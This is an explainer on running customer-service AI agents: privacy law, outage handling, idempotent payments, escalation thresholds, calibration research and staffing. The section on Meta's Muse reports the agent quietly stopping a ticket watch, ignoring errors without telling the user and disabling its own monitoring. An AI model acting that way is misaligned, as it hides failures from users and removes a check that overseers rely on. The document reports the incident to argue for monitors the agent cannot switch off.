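The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Brazil's equivalent, the LGPD, limit what a company can do with personal data. The LGPD applies to Nubank's Brazilian customers. Under both laws, a company must have a specific purpose for using personal data and can't reuse the data for an incompatible one. It may use only the data the purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. It must also keep the data secure and delete it when the purpose no longer justifies keeping it, unless another law or a recognised exception applies.

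Agents make it harder to define the purpose for using a customer's data. "Help the user" could justify reading almost anything, while "answer questions about card delivery" is specific enough to exclude a customer's investment history. A developer can narrow the purpose by defining one for each permission, such as reading notifications to remind the user of calendar events. A reminder about a sister's Signal message would then fall outside the purpose, even if the phone's settings allowed it.

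Data minimisation is also harder when nobody can predict which steps the agent will take, because a company might be tempted to load a customer's whole profile at the start in case the agent needs it. Compliance is easier if the agent requests each item only when the conversation requires it. The company can then see from the log why the agent used each item.

A company that hires an outside model provider usually remains responsible for how the provider handles its customers' data, and the GDPR requires a contract that sets out what the provider may do. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The company can't fully answer these requests unless it knows where every copy is, including any in the agent's stored notes. Customers also have rights over decisions that software makes alone, including the right to human review in some cases.

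Both laws require companies to report serious leaks. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Brazil's regulator allows three working days. If Meta offered Muse in Europe and an employee there reported seeing a stranger's bank balance, the company would have about three days to find out whether the balance was real. An invented balance might not be a breach, but if Muse presented it as the user's own, it could still violate the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

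## What happens when the model or a tool fails

An agent depends on a model, a set of tools and the networks between them, and any of these can fail in the middle of a customer's request. In an outage, the software receives an error message indicating that the request failed. When a payment system doesn't respond in time, the software can't determine whether the payment went through. A background task may stop without producing any error.

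Different failures need different responses. Retrying a request often works in a brief outage, but it could charge the customer twice if the first payment succeeded. Retrying also can't help when a task has stopped and nobody knows.

### Alibaba's overloaded shopping agent

The Chinese company Alibaba lets people order and pay for goods inside its chatbot, Qwen. On 6 February 2026, it began a 3 billion yuan (US$430 million) promotion. Users received 25-yuan vouchers for milk tea at more than 300,000 shops, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The rush overwhelmed Qwen's systems the same day. An Alibaba official quoted in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* said the company was urgently adding resources.

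Alibaba reported 10 million orders in the first nine hours, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail, *Qwen hits capacity* (2026). That averages about 310 orders a second, not counting failed attempts. The research firm QuestMobile estimated that more than 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February (Michigan Public, 2026), but Alibaba has not published its own figure.

On Sunday, Qwen's official account asked users to give the chatbot a break. By Monday the chatbot had stopped issuing vouchers and was turning down purchases, though it still answered messages. It also told users that their vouchers would remain valid until 28 February, which gave them less reason to keep trying. Alibaba declined to comment on the technical problems, so it isn't clear whether the model, the ordering system or something else failed first.

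### How retries make an overload worse

Many faults last only a moment, so software usually sends a failed request again. The Amazon Web Services guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends waiting longer after each failure. It also recommends adding a random delay, or jitter, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment.

Suppose the software makes up to three retries and each attempt fails with probability f. The average number of attempts per request is

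1 + f + f² + f³

If an agent retries each failed call up to three times and 1% of attempts fail, it makes an average of about 1.01 attempts per call, so retries add almost no traffic. If half of attempts fail, the average is almost 1.9. If all of them fail, it is 4, so retries quadruple the traffic when the system is least able to handle it.

Retries can make even a small overload grow. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients resend a second later along with the new requests. The load rises to 10,200 requests a second, then 10,300, and the server may eventually crash. If new requests then fall to 9,000 a second, the retries may still keep it overloaded.

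Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. AWS calculates that three attempts at each of five layers could increase the load on a database 243 times. An agent adds more layers. If a payment tool makes four attempts each time the model calls it, the model calls it three times per message, and the customer sends the message twice, the payment system could receive 24 requests for one payment.

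AWS advises retrying at only one layer in most cases. Google suggests limiting each server's retries, such as to 60 a minute, and failing requests instead of retrying them once the limit is reached. Neither measure stops customers from resending their messages, but telling them when to try again might.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that temporarily blocks calls to a failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after electrical switches. When the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts the failures. If too many occur within a set period, the breaker opens and immediately rejects every call. After a set time, it becomes half-open and allows a few trial calls. It closes again if they all succeed and reopens if any fails.

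If the hypothetical bank's model provider stopped responding, a ten-second timeout and three retries would make every customer wait at least 40 seconds before the bank's software gave up. At a million conversations a day, about 700 customers would start that wait each minute. If the circuit breaker opened after 100 failures, most of them would get another form of help straight away.

A separate circuit breaker for each model and tool works better than a single one for the whole agent, because a fault in payments shouldn't block delivery lookups. AWS is cautious about breakers because they are hard to test and can delay recovery, and it prefers to limit retries. Breakers respond only to errors that software can detect, so a model that returns fluent but wrong answers will not trip one.

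### The order of fallback

A fallback is what the service does when the model, a tool or a check fails. A sensible first choice is the fallback that preserves the most service. The table shows a possible order of fallbacks for a bank customer whose new card never arrived.

| Fallback | What the customer gets | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A slightly slower reply | The retries fail or the breaker is open |
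| Another model | The same conversation with a different model | The model also fails, or the bank hasn't tested it on this task |
| Fixed workflow | The tracking status and a menu with an option to replace the card | The case doesn't fit the menu |
| A person | An employee who takes over the case | No employee is free |
| Saved request | A statement that the bank has saved the request but not completed it | |

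The bank can skip any option that depends on the failed component. If the order system is down, a second model can't look up the card either, and an employee may not be able to. The software should then save the request immediately. If the model that checks planned actions is down, the agent can keep looking things up, but the software should block write actions until the check works again.

The final message should state exactly what has and hasn't happened, for example: "We've saved your request for a new card, but we haven't ordered it yet. We'll update you by 6 p.m." Microsoft suggests recording failed requests and sending them again once the service recovers. An agent should check with the customer before resending a request, because the old card may have arrived in the meantime. The bank should also resend saved requests gradually to avoid another overload.

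Google warns that unused code often fails, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to test their reduced mode. A bank could similarly send 1% of card questions through the fixed workflow every day.

Brief faults can also affect a service. The Nubank agent that explains the bank's products raised customer satisfaction by 12.3 points in a live comparison, but its self-service rate (the share of requests settled without an employee) fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures of requests to the model. If they are right, these failures affected at least 1.5% of the agent's conversations, which would be 15,000 a day at the hypothetical bank. They report neither the failure rate nor a margin of error for the fall, so their explanation is plausible but hard to check.

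### Is a substitute model safe?

Switching to another model keeps the chat running, but the replies may be much worse. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns that falling back to a weaker model can make answers less accurate without triggering an alert. The paper classifies known kinds of failure but doesn't measure how often this happens. In Yano and colleagues' airline tests, the small Qwen3.5-4B succeeded only about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company replaced the larger model with the smaller one, most requests would fail, but the company would record no outage.

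A stronger model can also cause problems, as Nubank found when GPT-5 skipped customer lookups. Nubank runs its full set of tests before a planned model change reaches customers. An automatic switch during an outage leaves no time for those tests and might send every customer to the new model at once.

Conversations already under way are especially risky. If the first model requested a replacement card just before it failed, the substitute may have no record of the request and may order another. The software should give the substitute both the conversation and a record of completed and pending actions.

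Before an outage, a company can test the substitute model on the same tasks, with the instructions and tools it would use during one. It also has to repeat the tests whenever the instructions or tools change. Until the substitute passes, the company could limit it to answering questions with lookup tools. For a common request such as card tracking, a fixed workflow is probably safer than an untested model because developers have defined every step.

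The substitute must also be available when the first model fails. Two models from the same provider may depend on the same servers. Even a separate provider could become overloaded if many companies switch to it at once.

### A payment that times out

Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent to pay her rent of US$900, and she confirms the amount and the recipient. The software sends the request and waits ten seconds for a reply. The payment system moves the money after eight seconds, but its reply is lost to a network fault. The software reports a timeout to the agent, as it would if the request had never arrived.

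If the agent says the rent payment failed, the customer may pay again another way. If it wrongly says the payment succeeded, she may owe a late fee. Sending the request again could pay the landlord twice.

Actions that time out but still succeed will be common in a large service. AWS sets its timeouts by choosing an acceptable share of requests that time out even though they would have succeeded, such as 0.1%. The hypothetical bank handles 1.5 million irreversible actions a month, so at that rate 1,500 of them would time out and then succeed. If the software repeated each one, it would make 1,500 duplicates a month, but the bank's error budget allows only 30 irreversible errors in that time.

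The solution is to make the action idempotent, which means that repeating the request has no further effect. This usually requires a request key, a unique code that identifies one intended payment:

1. When the customer confirms the payment, the software creates a key and stores it with the details.
2. The software sends the key with the request. The payment system records the key and the payment together, so it can't save one without the other.
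3. After the timeout, the software sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment system finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again.

Gupta and colleagues require every action tool to be safe to call again, because models may retry after a fault or an unclear result. The software has to supply the key that identifies each payment. If the model created a new key for each attempt, the payment system would treat a retry as a new payment. Linking the key to the customer's confirmation ensures that each confirmation authorises only one payment. A key based only on the amount and the recipient would stop a customer from deliberately sending a friend US$20 twice.

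The payment system also has to keep each key for as long as a retry could still arrive. If it deletes keys after a day and the bank resends a saved request after two, the customer could pay twice.

If retries also time out, the software can use the key to check whether the payment exists. Until that check returns a result, the agent should tell the customer that the outcome is unknown and ask her not to pay again yet.

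A personal agent that buys through a website usually can't add a request key, because the shop controls the checkout. Before retrying a purchase, the agent should look for the order in the user's account or for a confirmation email. Muse's single-use card numbers should also prevent a duplicate purchase, unless Muse requests a new number for the second attempt.

### What a later action can't undo

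After an agent does the wrong thing, the company may be able to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. For example, it can refund a charge, cancel a booking or block a card mailed to the wrong address.

When one step of a task fails, the agent often has to decide whether to undo the steps it has already completed. Suppose a travel-booking agent books a flight and then finds that the hotel is full. It could look for another hotel or cancel the flight, but cancelling may cost money. The agent can reduce this risk by making refundable reservations first and buying anything non-refundable only once everything else is booked. If it does have to cancel, the cancellation request needs its own idempotency key, because it can also time out.

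The company should establish what happened before it compensates anyone. Otherwise, it may give money away by refunding a payment that never went through, or move the money twice by refunding one that is still pending.

The company can't undo some effects of a mistake. A refund returns the customer's US$900, but if the duplicate payment emptied her account, she may already have missed another bill. A follow-up email can correct an earlier one, but the recipient has already read the first. The company can't take back a home address once a stranger has seen it. Checks and confirmations before the action matter more in these cases, because the company can't rely on fixing the mistake later.

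### The ticket watch that stopped

In the week Meta released Muse, an employee described asking it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, according to internal posts that Reuters saw, NDTV reports. It also ignored other errors without telling the employee and at times turned off its monitoring "for no apparent reason". The cause is unclear, and Meta did not immediately respond to questions.

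Fifteen minutes is about 1% of a day, so a user who expected Muse to watch all day would have had almost no chance of getting a ticket released at a random time. The user also had no way to notice, because they would get no messages whether the agent had found no tickets or had stopped looking.

A heartbeat can reveal such a stop. The software records the time of each successful page check by the agent, and a separate program restarts the task if too many checks are missing. The agent shouldn't be able to turn this program off, since Muse apparently disabled its own monitoring.

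The heartbeat should record useful work. If the website logs the agent out, the agent may keep refreshing a login page for hours. The software should therefore record a heartbeat only when the page loads and shows whether tickets are available.

The number of failed checks that triggers an alert also matters. Suppose the agent checks once a minute and 1% of checks fail at random. Alerting the user after every failed check would cause about 14 false alerts a day. Waiting for three failures in a row would reduce that to about one every two years, if the failures are independent, and would still detect a real stop within about three minutes.

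Every task needs a deadline as well as a heartbeat. Vinay notes that agents can repeat steps indefinitely without producing an error. If each step looks like useful work, the heartbeat continues. When a user wants two tickets by 6 p.m. on Friday, the software should report at that time even if the agent is still working. Requests that a bank saves during an outage also need deadlines, or they could remain unfinished for weeks.

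The user should get a notice when a watch begins, when it ends and whenever a fault leaves a gap that could matter. A notice might read, "Muse couldn't check the page between 2:15 and 2:40 p.m. but is now watching again." For routine progress, the app can show the time of the last successful check, so people can confirm that the task is running without getting a message every hour.

### Turning off one capability

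When one tool is faulty, a company can turn it off and keep the rest of the service running. Google Search makes similar cuts under heavy load, searching less of its index and dropping some features, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Alibaba likewise paused Qwen's vouchers but kept the chatbot open. In the hypothetical bank, only one conversation in twenty involves an irreversible action, so the bank could block all such actions and still handle most requests.

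Like the bank's other limits, the off switch belongs in the software that runs the tools. A new instruction to the model might not reach conversations already in progress, but the software can check the switch before every refund, including refunds the agent proposed minutes earlier. Microsoft recommends letting administrators open a circuit breaker by hand, and the same mechanism can serve as the off switch.

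When a refund tool is unavailable, the system should include that fact in the model's input. Otherwise the model may promise a refund before its call to the tool fails. It might also try to refund the customer another way, perhaps by adding a credit to their account. A bank should therefore have one switch that turns off every tool that pays money to customers.

An employee on duty should be able to use the switch within minutes, without waiting for engineers to release new software. The bank can require a second person's approval to turn the tool back on, because a short delay does less harm than restarting a faulty tool. The switch stops new refund requests, but the payment system may still complete those it has already received, so employees have to check each one and cancel or recover the payment where they can.

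## When the agent should escalate to a person

Some cases should go to a person no matter how confident the agent is, and a company can write rules for these before launch. For other cases, the company has to decide how confident the agent must be to act without escalating.

### Fixed triggers

Five triggers cover most of the clear cases: the customer asks for a person, the case lies outside the written procedures, the agent can't get the data it needs, the customer is distressed, or the company reserves the action for its staff. Nubank's limits on credit decisions are an example of a reserved action.

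Ordinary software can detect a failed lookup or block a reserved action without relying on the model's judgement. A request for a person is also easy to recognise, but a company still has to decide how quickly to grant it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service agent in which the model can propose a transfer but fixed code decides, based partly on counts of earlier transfer requests and clarifying questions. This prevents a single stray keyword from ending the conversation and stops the agent from asking questions forever. The paper doesn't publish the limits. A company that wants to save on staff could set them so high that customers give up, so a sensible rule might let the agent offer its own help once and transfer the customer at the second request.

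Recognising that no procedure fits is harder for an agent. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for agents and employees who share work, has the agent record why it stopped, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If hundreds of fee disputes stop for lack of evidence, the agent probably needs another lookup tool.

The protocol also lets an agent ask an employee a single question and keep the case. In one example, a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends the employee a question with fixed options, and a default applies if nobody answers in time. This takes less effort than a full transfer, but the default should never be a write action. The agent could also just ask the customer here.

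### When a customer becomes upset

The best evidence on distress comes from a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that handled standardised requests. One algorithm checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and another for signs of frustration. Workers could also take over at any time.

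The table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that workers handled alone.

| Reason for transfer | Share of agent's chats | Chat length | Customers who returned within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
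| No transfer | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper reports changes in length of 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The table shows them converted to ordinary percentages.

Transfers made because the customer was frustrated had the worst results, and they tended to happen late in the chat. Workers who took over on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters. This is plausible, but the random assignment doesn't establish it, because they sorted the agent's chats by what happened in them and then matched each one to a human-handled chat that had started similarly. A chat in which the customer became angry may therefore have been matched with one in which the customer stayed calm, and some of the gap would probably exist whoever handled the chat. Only about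 17% of all chats received a rating.

Customers also gave low ratings when the agent finished without transferring them, even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that a person should have taken over.

Frustration is also difficult to measure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to help. More than 90% of its transfers were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one. But automated and human ratings of the conversations agreed only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76% to 92% on objective criteria. A company could supplement a frustration score with simpler signs, such as a customer asking the same question three times. It should probably also accept some unnecessary early transfers,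 because late ones seem to go badly.

### The cost threshold

For uncertain cases, the company can compare the expected cost of letting the agent act with the cost of involving a person. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, E the cost of an error and S the cost of an escalation, including staff time and the customer's wait. If the agent acts, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × E

If it escalates, the cost is S. Acting is cheaper when

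(1 − p) × E < S

which rearranges to

p > 1 − S/E

If an escalation costs US$5 and an error costs US$50, the agent should act only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 5/50, or 90%. If an error costs US$500, the threshold rises to 99%.

The same agent therefore needs different thresholds for different actions. Using the invented costs in the section on error budgets, it should be more than 67% sure before taking a reversible action and more than 99.4% sure before taking an irreversible one. In that example, a wrong answer costs US$2 on average, less than an escalation, so an agent following this rule would never escalate a simple question. That would be a mistake in a case like Moffatt's, where the customer spent hundreds of dollars because of the answer.

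### What the threshold assumes

The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's actual success rate. Overconfidence does far more damage when errors are expensive. Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of success by five percentage points. If an error costs US$50 and the threshold is 90%, the agent will act on cases where its true chance is 85%. Each of those cases has an expected cost of US$7.50, compared with US$5 for an escalation. If an error costs US$500 and the threshold is 99%, the agent will act when its true chance is 94%, and the expected cost rises to US$30.

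The rule also assumes that the person is always right. If employees get a share q of these cases wrong, an escalation costs S + q × E, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − q − S/E

If the employee error rate q is 3%, the thresholds in the two examples fall from 90% to 87% and from 99% to 96%. The company should measure q on escalated cases because these are likely to be harder than average.

Finally, the rule treats the cost of an escalation as fixed, but it rises when customers have to queue. If the cost rises from US$5 to US$20 during a busy hour, the threshold for a US$50 error drops from 90% to 60%. The agent would then take more risks just when employees have the least time to notice its mistakes. For reserved actions, the company should let the customer wait for an employee.

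Even when all three assumptions hold, the rule only minimises average cost and doesn't keep errors within a set limit. At the 99.4% threshold for irreversible actions, the agent could act on a case with a 1 in 160 chance of error, while the invented bank tolerated an average of one error per 50,000 such actions. For the formula to give a threshold that strict (99.998%), the bank would have to put the cost of each error at US$250,000. It would also need a confidence score that can distinguish a 99.4% chance of being correct from a 99.998% chance, and testing that would take a very large number of cases. For its most harmful actions, a company should therefore rely on fixed triggers and limits in code, and use the threshold for errors it can tolerate occasionally.

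### The "Act or Escalate?" experiments

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated. They then test whether eight language models follow it, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The main tasks, drawn from records of human decisions, were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set, about ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a secondary check.

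Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and usually a signal of how predictable such cases were. For example, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then made a yes-or-no prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

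All eight models escalated less when the signal indicated higher accuracy, but their overall caution varied widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to estimate its "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, so it usually acted even when its prediction was little better than a coin toss. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that the fitted line had them escalating more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Some models' actual escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, so the threshold is only a rough summary.

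A model's size didn't predict how readily it escalated. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 81%, compared with 56% for the smaller one. In the GPT-5 family, the smaller model had the higher threshold, at 91% compared with 53% for the larger one. A company that switches to a bigger model from the same developer could therefore see escalations rise or fall sharply, even if the new model is more accurate.

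To estimate how accurate each model took itself to be, the researchers measured how often it escalated without the signal. If a model escalated as often as it had with a signal of 85%, they recorded its self-estimated accuracy as 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). The method is indirect because it assumes that a model applies the same escalation threshold with and without a signal.

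Some of the worst errors did not show up in the averages. GPT-5-mini's self-estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A support agent might similarly be too cautious about deliveries and too confident about fees, and neither problem would show up in an overall calibration score.

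The researchers then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the correct confidence threshold for acting 75%. They also tested the models with more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
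| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason about them. Even with both the stated costs and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, versus 250 in the others, so their results are less precise.

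Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written solutions that took the accuracy from the signal, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% covers cost ratios from 2 to 50 and is inflated by the high ones. When an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, so a made-up 80% still leads to the right decision in most cases. When an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, and the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

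The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule, but not to judge when its own answers were likely to be wrong. A company can have ordinary code apply the rule, but finding a trustworthy value for p is difficult. One option is to use the agent's measured success rate on each kind of request, such as 97% for delivery questions and 80% for disputed fees, and update it as new results come in.

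### Why conversations are harder

In these experiments, the model made one prediction and had one chance to escalate. A support agent can escalate at any point in a conversation and may miss the best moment. If the agent is unsure which of two fees to refund, it should stop before issuing the refund, because an employee who takes over afterwards can only try to repair any mistake. The agent can also ask the customer for more information, which the experiments didn't allow. The drawbacks of escalating may also change as the customer becomes more frustrated.

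Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to the whole conversation. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the task as a whole. As with the ten-step conversations in the section on error budgets, the chance of finishing without an error depends on whether errors tend to fall in the same conversations. The confidence at each step can be accurate whether or not they do, but the right escalation decision may differ.

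Lin and colleagues also examined four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in the tasks, and averaging over all steps hid it. A company should therefore check calibration separately for the early and late parts of conversations.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

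DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju draw on two older lines of machine-learning research. One is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a cutoff. Researchers measure coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the cutoff usually lowers both.

For a support agent, coverage is closely related to the self-service rate. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to employees, but this lowers the self-service rate. An agent's satisfaction score therefore means little unless the company also reports how many cases the agent escalated.

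Escalation helps the customer only if the employee who takes over gets the case right. If an agent escalates ten cases it would have got wrong, its own accuracy rises even if employees get all ten wrong too.

Learning to defer takes the person's abilities into account. Suppose an agent is right about 85% of questions on a complicated fee, and employees are right about 75%. Selective prediction with a 90% cutoff would send these questions to the employees and produce more errors. A system that learns to defer uses records of both the agent's and the employees' decisions, so it can keep these questions and transfer others that employees handle better. But the company needs reliable records of how often its staff are wrong, which few companies have, and these records go out of date when employees leave or policies change.

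### Stated confidence and agreement between runs

Both methods need to estimate whether the agent is right. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares three kinds of estimate. A developer can ask the model for a score from 0 to 100, generate several answers and measure how many agree, or use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. One version of the third kind estimates whether the conversation so far contains enough information to settle the answer. This is useful when the model has guessed correctly but other answers are still possible. A bank could use it before a refund to check whether the customer has said enough to identify the fee.

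An agent's stated confidence is easy to obtain but often unreliable. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared it with agreement between runs on 100 questions that required an agent to search several documents. Each was scored on discrimination, which is how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across three models, stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, while agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74. Combining the two didn't improve on agreement alone. Newer models may do better, since the Princeton team found that discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks.

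Mehta also used 200 questions to test a simple form of selective prediction, in which the agent answered only when three runs agreed. For three of the four models, accuracy rose from 74–82% to about 88%, and the agent answered 54–62% of the questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, barely improved.

These gains might not justify letting the agent act. If an error costs US$50 and an escalation costs US$5, errors at 88% accuracy cost an average of US$6 per answer, which is more than escalating. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2%, which lowers the average to US$4.90, but the agent then answered only 48% of the questions. The extra runs would probably cost more than the ten cents saved by not escalating. Support requests may be easier than Mehta's questions, so a company would have to repeat the calculation with its own results.

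Agreement can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's tasks, depending on the model, the agent behaved consistently but its most common answer was wrong. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. *GraphACM* (2026) also measures consistency, but advises against authorising consequential actions on that basis alone.

Mehta's agent only searched documents, so it could repeat each task safely. A bank can't repeat a refund to check whether the results match, but it could have the model plan the refund three times, using only lookup tools, and compare the proposed tool calls before running any of them. If two plans name one fee and the third names another, the software could ask the customer which fee she means.

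Having the same model try again may not help. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an agreement score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, at 0.99. The system could replace low-agreement answers, but it succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks as a single attempt while making 4.3 times as many model calls. A good warning signal is useful only if whoever receives the case can do better, which is a reason to send the case to an employee instead of back to the model.

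### Signals from outside the model

Software can also look for signs of trouble that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a failed lookup, contradictory records, repeated calls to the same tool, a rejection by the checking model, or a customer who keeps correcting the agent. A company can test each sign on past conversations. If the agent fails in 3% of all conversations but in 20% of those with two failed lookups, a second failed lookup is a good reason to escalate.

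Signals like these take few resources to check, and employees can understand why a case reached them. But they miss errors when everything appears to work, such as a wrong refund from an agent that misread the policy. Comparing several runs on the same case might catch this if the agent misreads the policy only some of the time. If it misreads the policy every time, the company has to find the error by reviewing conversations the agent never escalated.

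## Staffing the human side and handing over a case

Escalation helps a customer only if an employee is free to take the case and can see what has already happened. A company therefore has to have enough staff to receive cases and plan the handover, meaning the transfer and the information that goes with it.

### What the employee needs to know

The bank customer whose US$900 rent payment timed out asks for a person, and the agent transfers her to an employee. The table shows what that employee should see.

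| The employee needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | She logged in by fingerprint at 2:02 p.m. and has passed no further checks |
| What she wants | Her rent to reach the landlord today |
| What the agent did | Sent one payment request at 2:06 p.m. |
| What is still uncertain | Whether the payment went through, with the request key that identifies it |
| What the agent told her | Not to pay again until the bank knows the outcome |
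| Why the agent stopped | Two status checks also timed out |

The uncertain payment is the most important entry, because an employee who doesn't know about it may send the rent again as a new payment.

Software should fill in the identity checks and the agent's actions in the handover note from its own records, because the model might describe a payment as complete when it has only requested one. The model can summarise what the customer wants. The employee should be able to open the full conversation. Once the employee takes over, the software should block the agent's write actions so that they don't both try to fix the same payment.

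Gupta and colleagues want transfers to preserve the full context because a customer's satisfaction depends on the whole experience, including what happens after the transfer. Nubank's agents already keep a working memory of the details a customer has given, the results from tools and the current step of the routine. This memory is mainly meant to prevent repeated lookups, but an employee taking over the case needs much the same record.

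Customers who have to repeat themselves after a handover, usually when something has already gone wrong, learn that the company kept no useful record of what they said. That gives them little reason to trust its next promise. The employee should still run a new identity check before changing an address or raising a payment limit, and explain why to the customer, because a thief with a stolen, unlocked phone would arrive with the same handover note as the real customer.

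### How many employees are enough?

Suppose the bank handles 40,000 conversations in a busy hour and 5% of them, or 2,000, escalate. If each case takes an employee six minutes, the bank needs 200 employees working the whole hour. A team of 210 can cope, but it would fall behind if the escalation rate rose above 5.25%.

Cases arrive at random, so sometimes many arrive together and customers have to wait. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long in 1917, for telephone exchanges. In his formula, now known as Erlang C, a is the load (here 200), N is the number of employees and h is the average time per case. The chance that a customer has to wait is

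P = [(a^N / N!) × N/(N − a)] / [Σ a^k/k! + (a^N / N!) × N/(N − a)]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1. The average wait, counting customers who don't wait at all, is

P × h / (N − a)

The term N − a is the number of spare employees. Because it is in the denominator, the wait grows without limit as it approaches zero.

| Employees | Share of their time on cases | Customers who wait | Average wait |
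|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 91% | 11% | 2 seconds |
| 210 | 95% | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 205 | 98% | 63% | 45 seconds |
| 202 | 99% | 84% | 2.5 minutes |
| 201 | 99.5% | 92% | 5.5 minutes |

Cutting the bank's team from 220 employees to 210 adds 12 seconds to the average wait. Cutting nine more adds over five minutes. With 200 employees the queue never stabilizes, because the team has no spare time to recover from a busy spell. Having employees idle for 5% of the day keeps the queue short, though a manager might see it as a sign that the team is too large.

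Small teams need more spare capacity than large ones to keep waits short. Suppose the bank divided its 210 employees into ten specialist teams of 21, each with a tenth of the cases. Employees would be just as busy, but the average wait would rise from 14 seconds to about 4.6 minutes, because one team could have a queue while another had people free. Training employees to cover a second kind of case avoids much of this increase.

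A poor handover also uses up capacity. If employees spend 18 extra seconds per case asking for details the agent already had, the load rises from 200 to 210, which leaves the team of 210 with no spare capacity.

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that nobody gives up waiting. It works reasonably well for planning an ordinary hour, but its assumptions don't hold when thousands of customers have the same problem in the same hour.

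### When escalations rise everywhere at once

If the escalation rate rises from 5% to 7%, the team receives 2,800 cases an hour but can finish only 2,100, so the backlog grows by 700 an hour. Customers who join the queue after one hour wait about 20 minutes, and those who join after two hours wait about 40.

Recovery takes much longer than the surge. If the rate returns to 5% after two hours, 1,400 cases are still waiting, and the team can clear only 100 more cases each hour than arrive, so it would need 14 hours to catch up. In practice, some customers will give up, and others will write again through another channel and add to the load.

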